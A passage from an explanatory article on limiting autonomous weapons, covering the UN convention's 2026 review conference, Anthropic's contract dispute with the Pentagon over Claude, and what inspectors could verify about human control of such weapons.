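By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, about 55% of its members. On 12 November, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, did not grant the mandate.

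Instead, the governments gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that in 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

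Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remains possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports, and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. They would get stronger rules, but the United States and Russia probably would not sign. A treaty without the main military powers could still influence what other countries buy and what allies are willing to do together. It would do little, at least at first, to change the weapons those powers use.

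### Limits by contract

A company that supplies AI to a military can also try to set limits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Pentagon refused and insisted on access for "any lawful use". The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

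The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A US appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A contract can take effect without the agreement of 128 governments, and a court may enforce it. But it binds only one supplier, and the customer can go to another. The supplier may also be unable to see how a military customer uses its model. If a contract's limits refer to government policy, they may loosen when the government rewrites that policy. A clause against "fully autonomous weapons" does not by itself specify what the person involved must know or do, so a weapon with a hurried human approval step might comply.

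### What inspectors could verify

Neither UN text seems to provide for international inspectors. Under the December draft, each state reviews its own weapons and investigates its own incidents. States may choose to exchange review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey insisted that the final report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. By contrast, UN Regulation 157 requires carmakers to get official approval for a Level 3 car and to let investigators read its records.

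If a future instrument provided for inspections, inspectors could learn little from the hardware, because the same drone may wait for an operator's approval with one version of its software and choose its own targets with the next. A definition based on what a weapon can do would help somewhat, since inspectors would not have to prove which mode was on during an attack. But they would still need to examine the software or test the weapon.

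| Requirement | Possible evidence | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon stops in time | Trials on a range, including with a jammed link | Whether anybody would send the order |
| It stays within its limits | Trials and position records | Whether the limits suited the place |
| It does not change its own mission | Trials, and a comparison of the software before and after | What a later update does |
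| A person judged the attack lawful | A timed record of who set the limits and why | Whether the judgement was genuine |
| Users understand the weapon | Asking them to predict what it will do | How they decide under fire |
| Users resist automation bias | Exercises with unannounced errors | What they do after months without errors |

Measures that constrain the machine are the easiest to verify. Engineers can repeat a deactivation trial hundreds of times, but they cannot repeat a test of how a commander reacts to being surprised for the first time. Negotiators may therefore settle for rules about perimeters and off switches. Such rules are worth having, but a weapon that always stops on time may still attack the wrong vehicles before then.

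Testing whether a commander understands a weapon need not expose its secrets, such as its source code. An inspector could describe 20 unfamiliar situations, ask whether the weapon would attack a given object in each, and compare the commander's answers with what the weapon does in a simulator. If the weapon attacks in half of the situations and the commander gets 12 of the 20 right, that is poor evidence of understanding, because someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. Such a commander probably cannot anticipate the weapon's effects, even if the training records are good.

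Records of real attacks are better evidence of a failure of judgement than of good judgement. An officer who authorised 60 separate attacks in an hour had an average of one minute for each, too little to assess most targets from scratch. But an officer who took an hour to authorise one attack may have thought carefully or may have been doing something else.

Armies will not want to show such records to outsiders during a war, but they could deposit a digital fingerprint of each record with an independent body. This is a short code computed from the file that does not reveal its contents. An altered file would produce a different code. If an attack were later investigated, the army would have to produce a record that matched the deposited code. This would expose later tampering, but it would not catch an officer who wrote down a false reason at the time or an army that kept no record of the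 attack.
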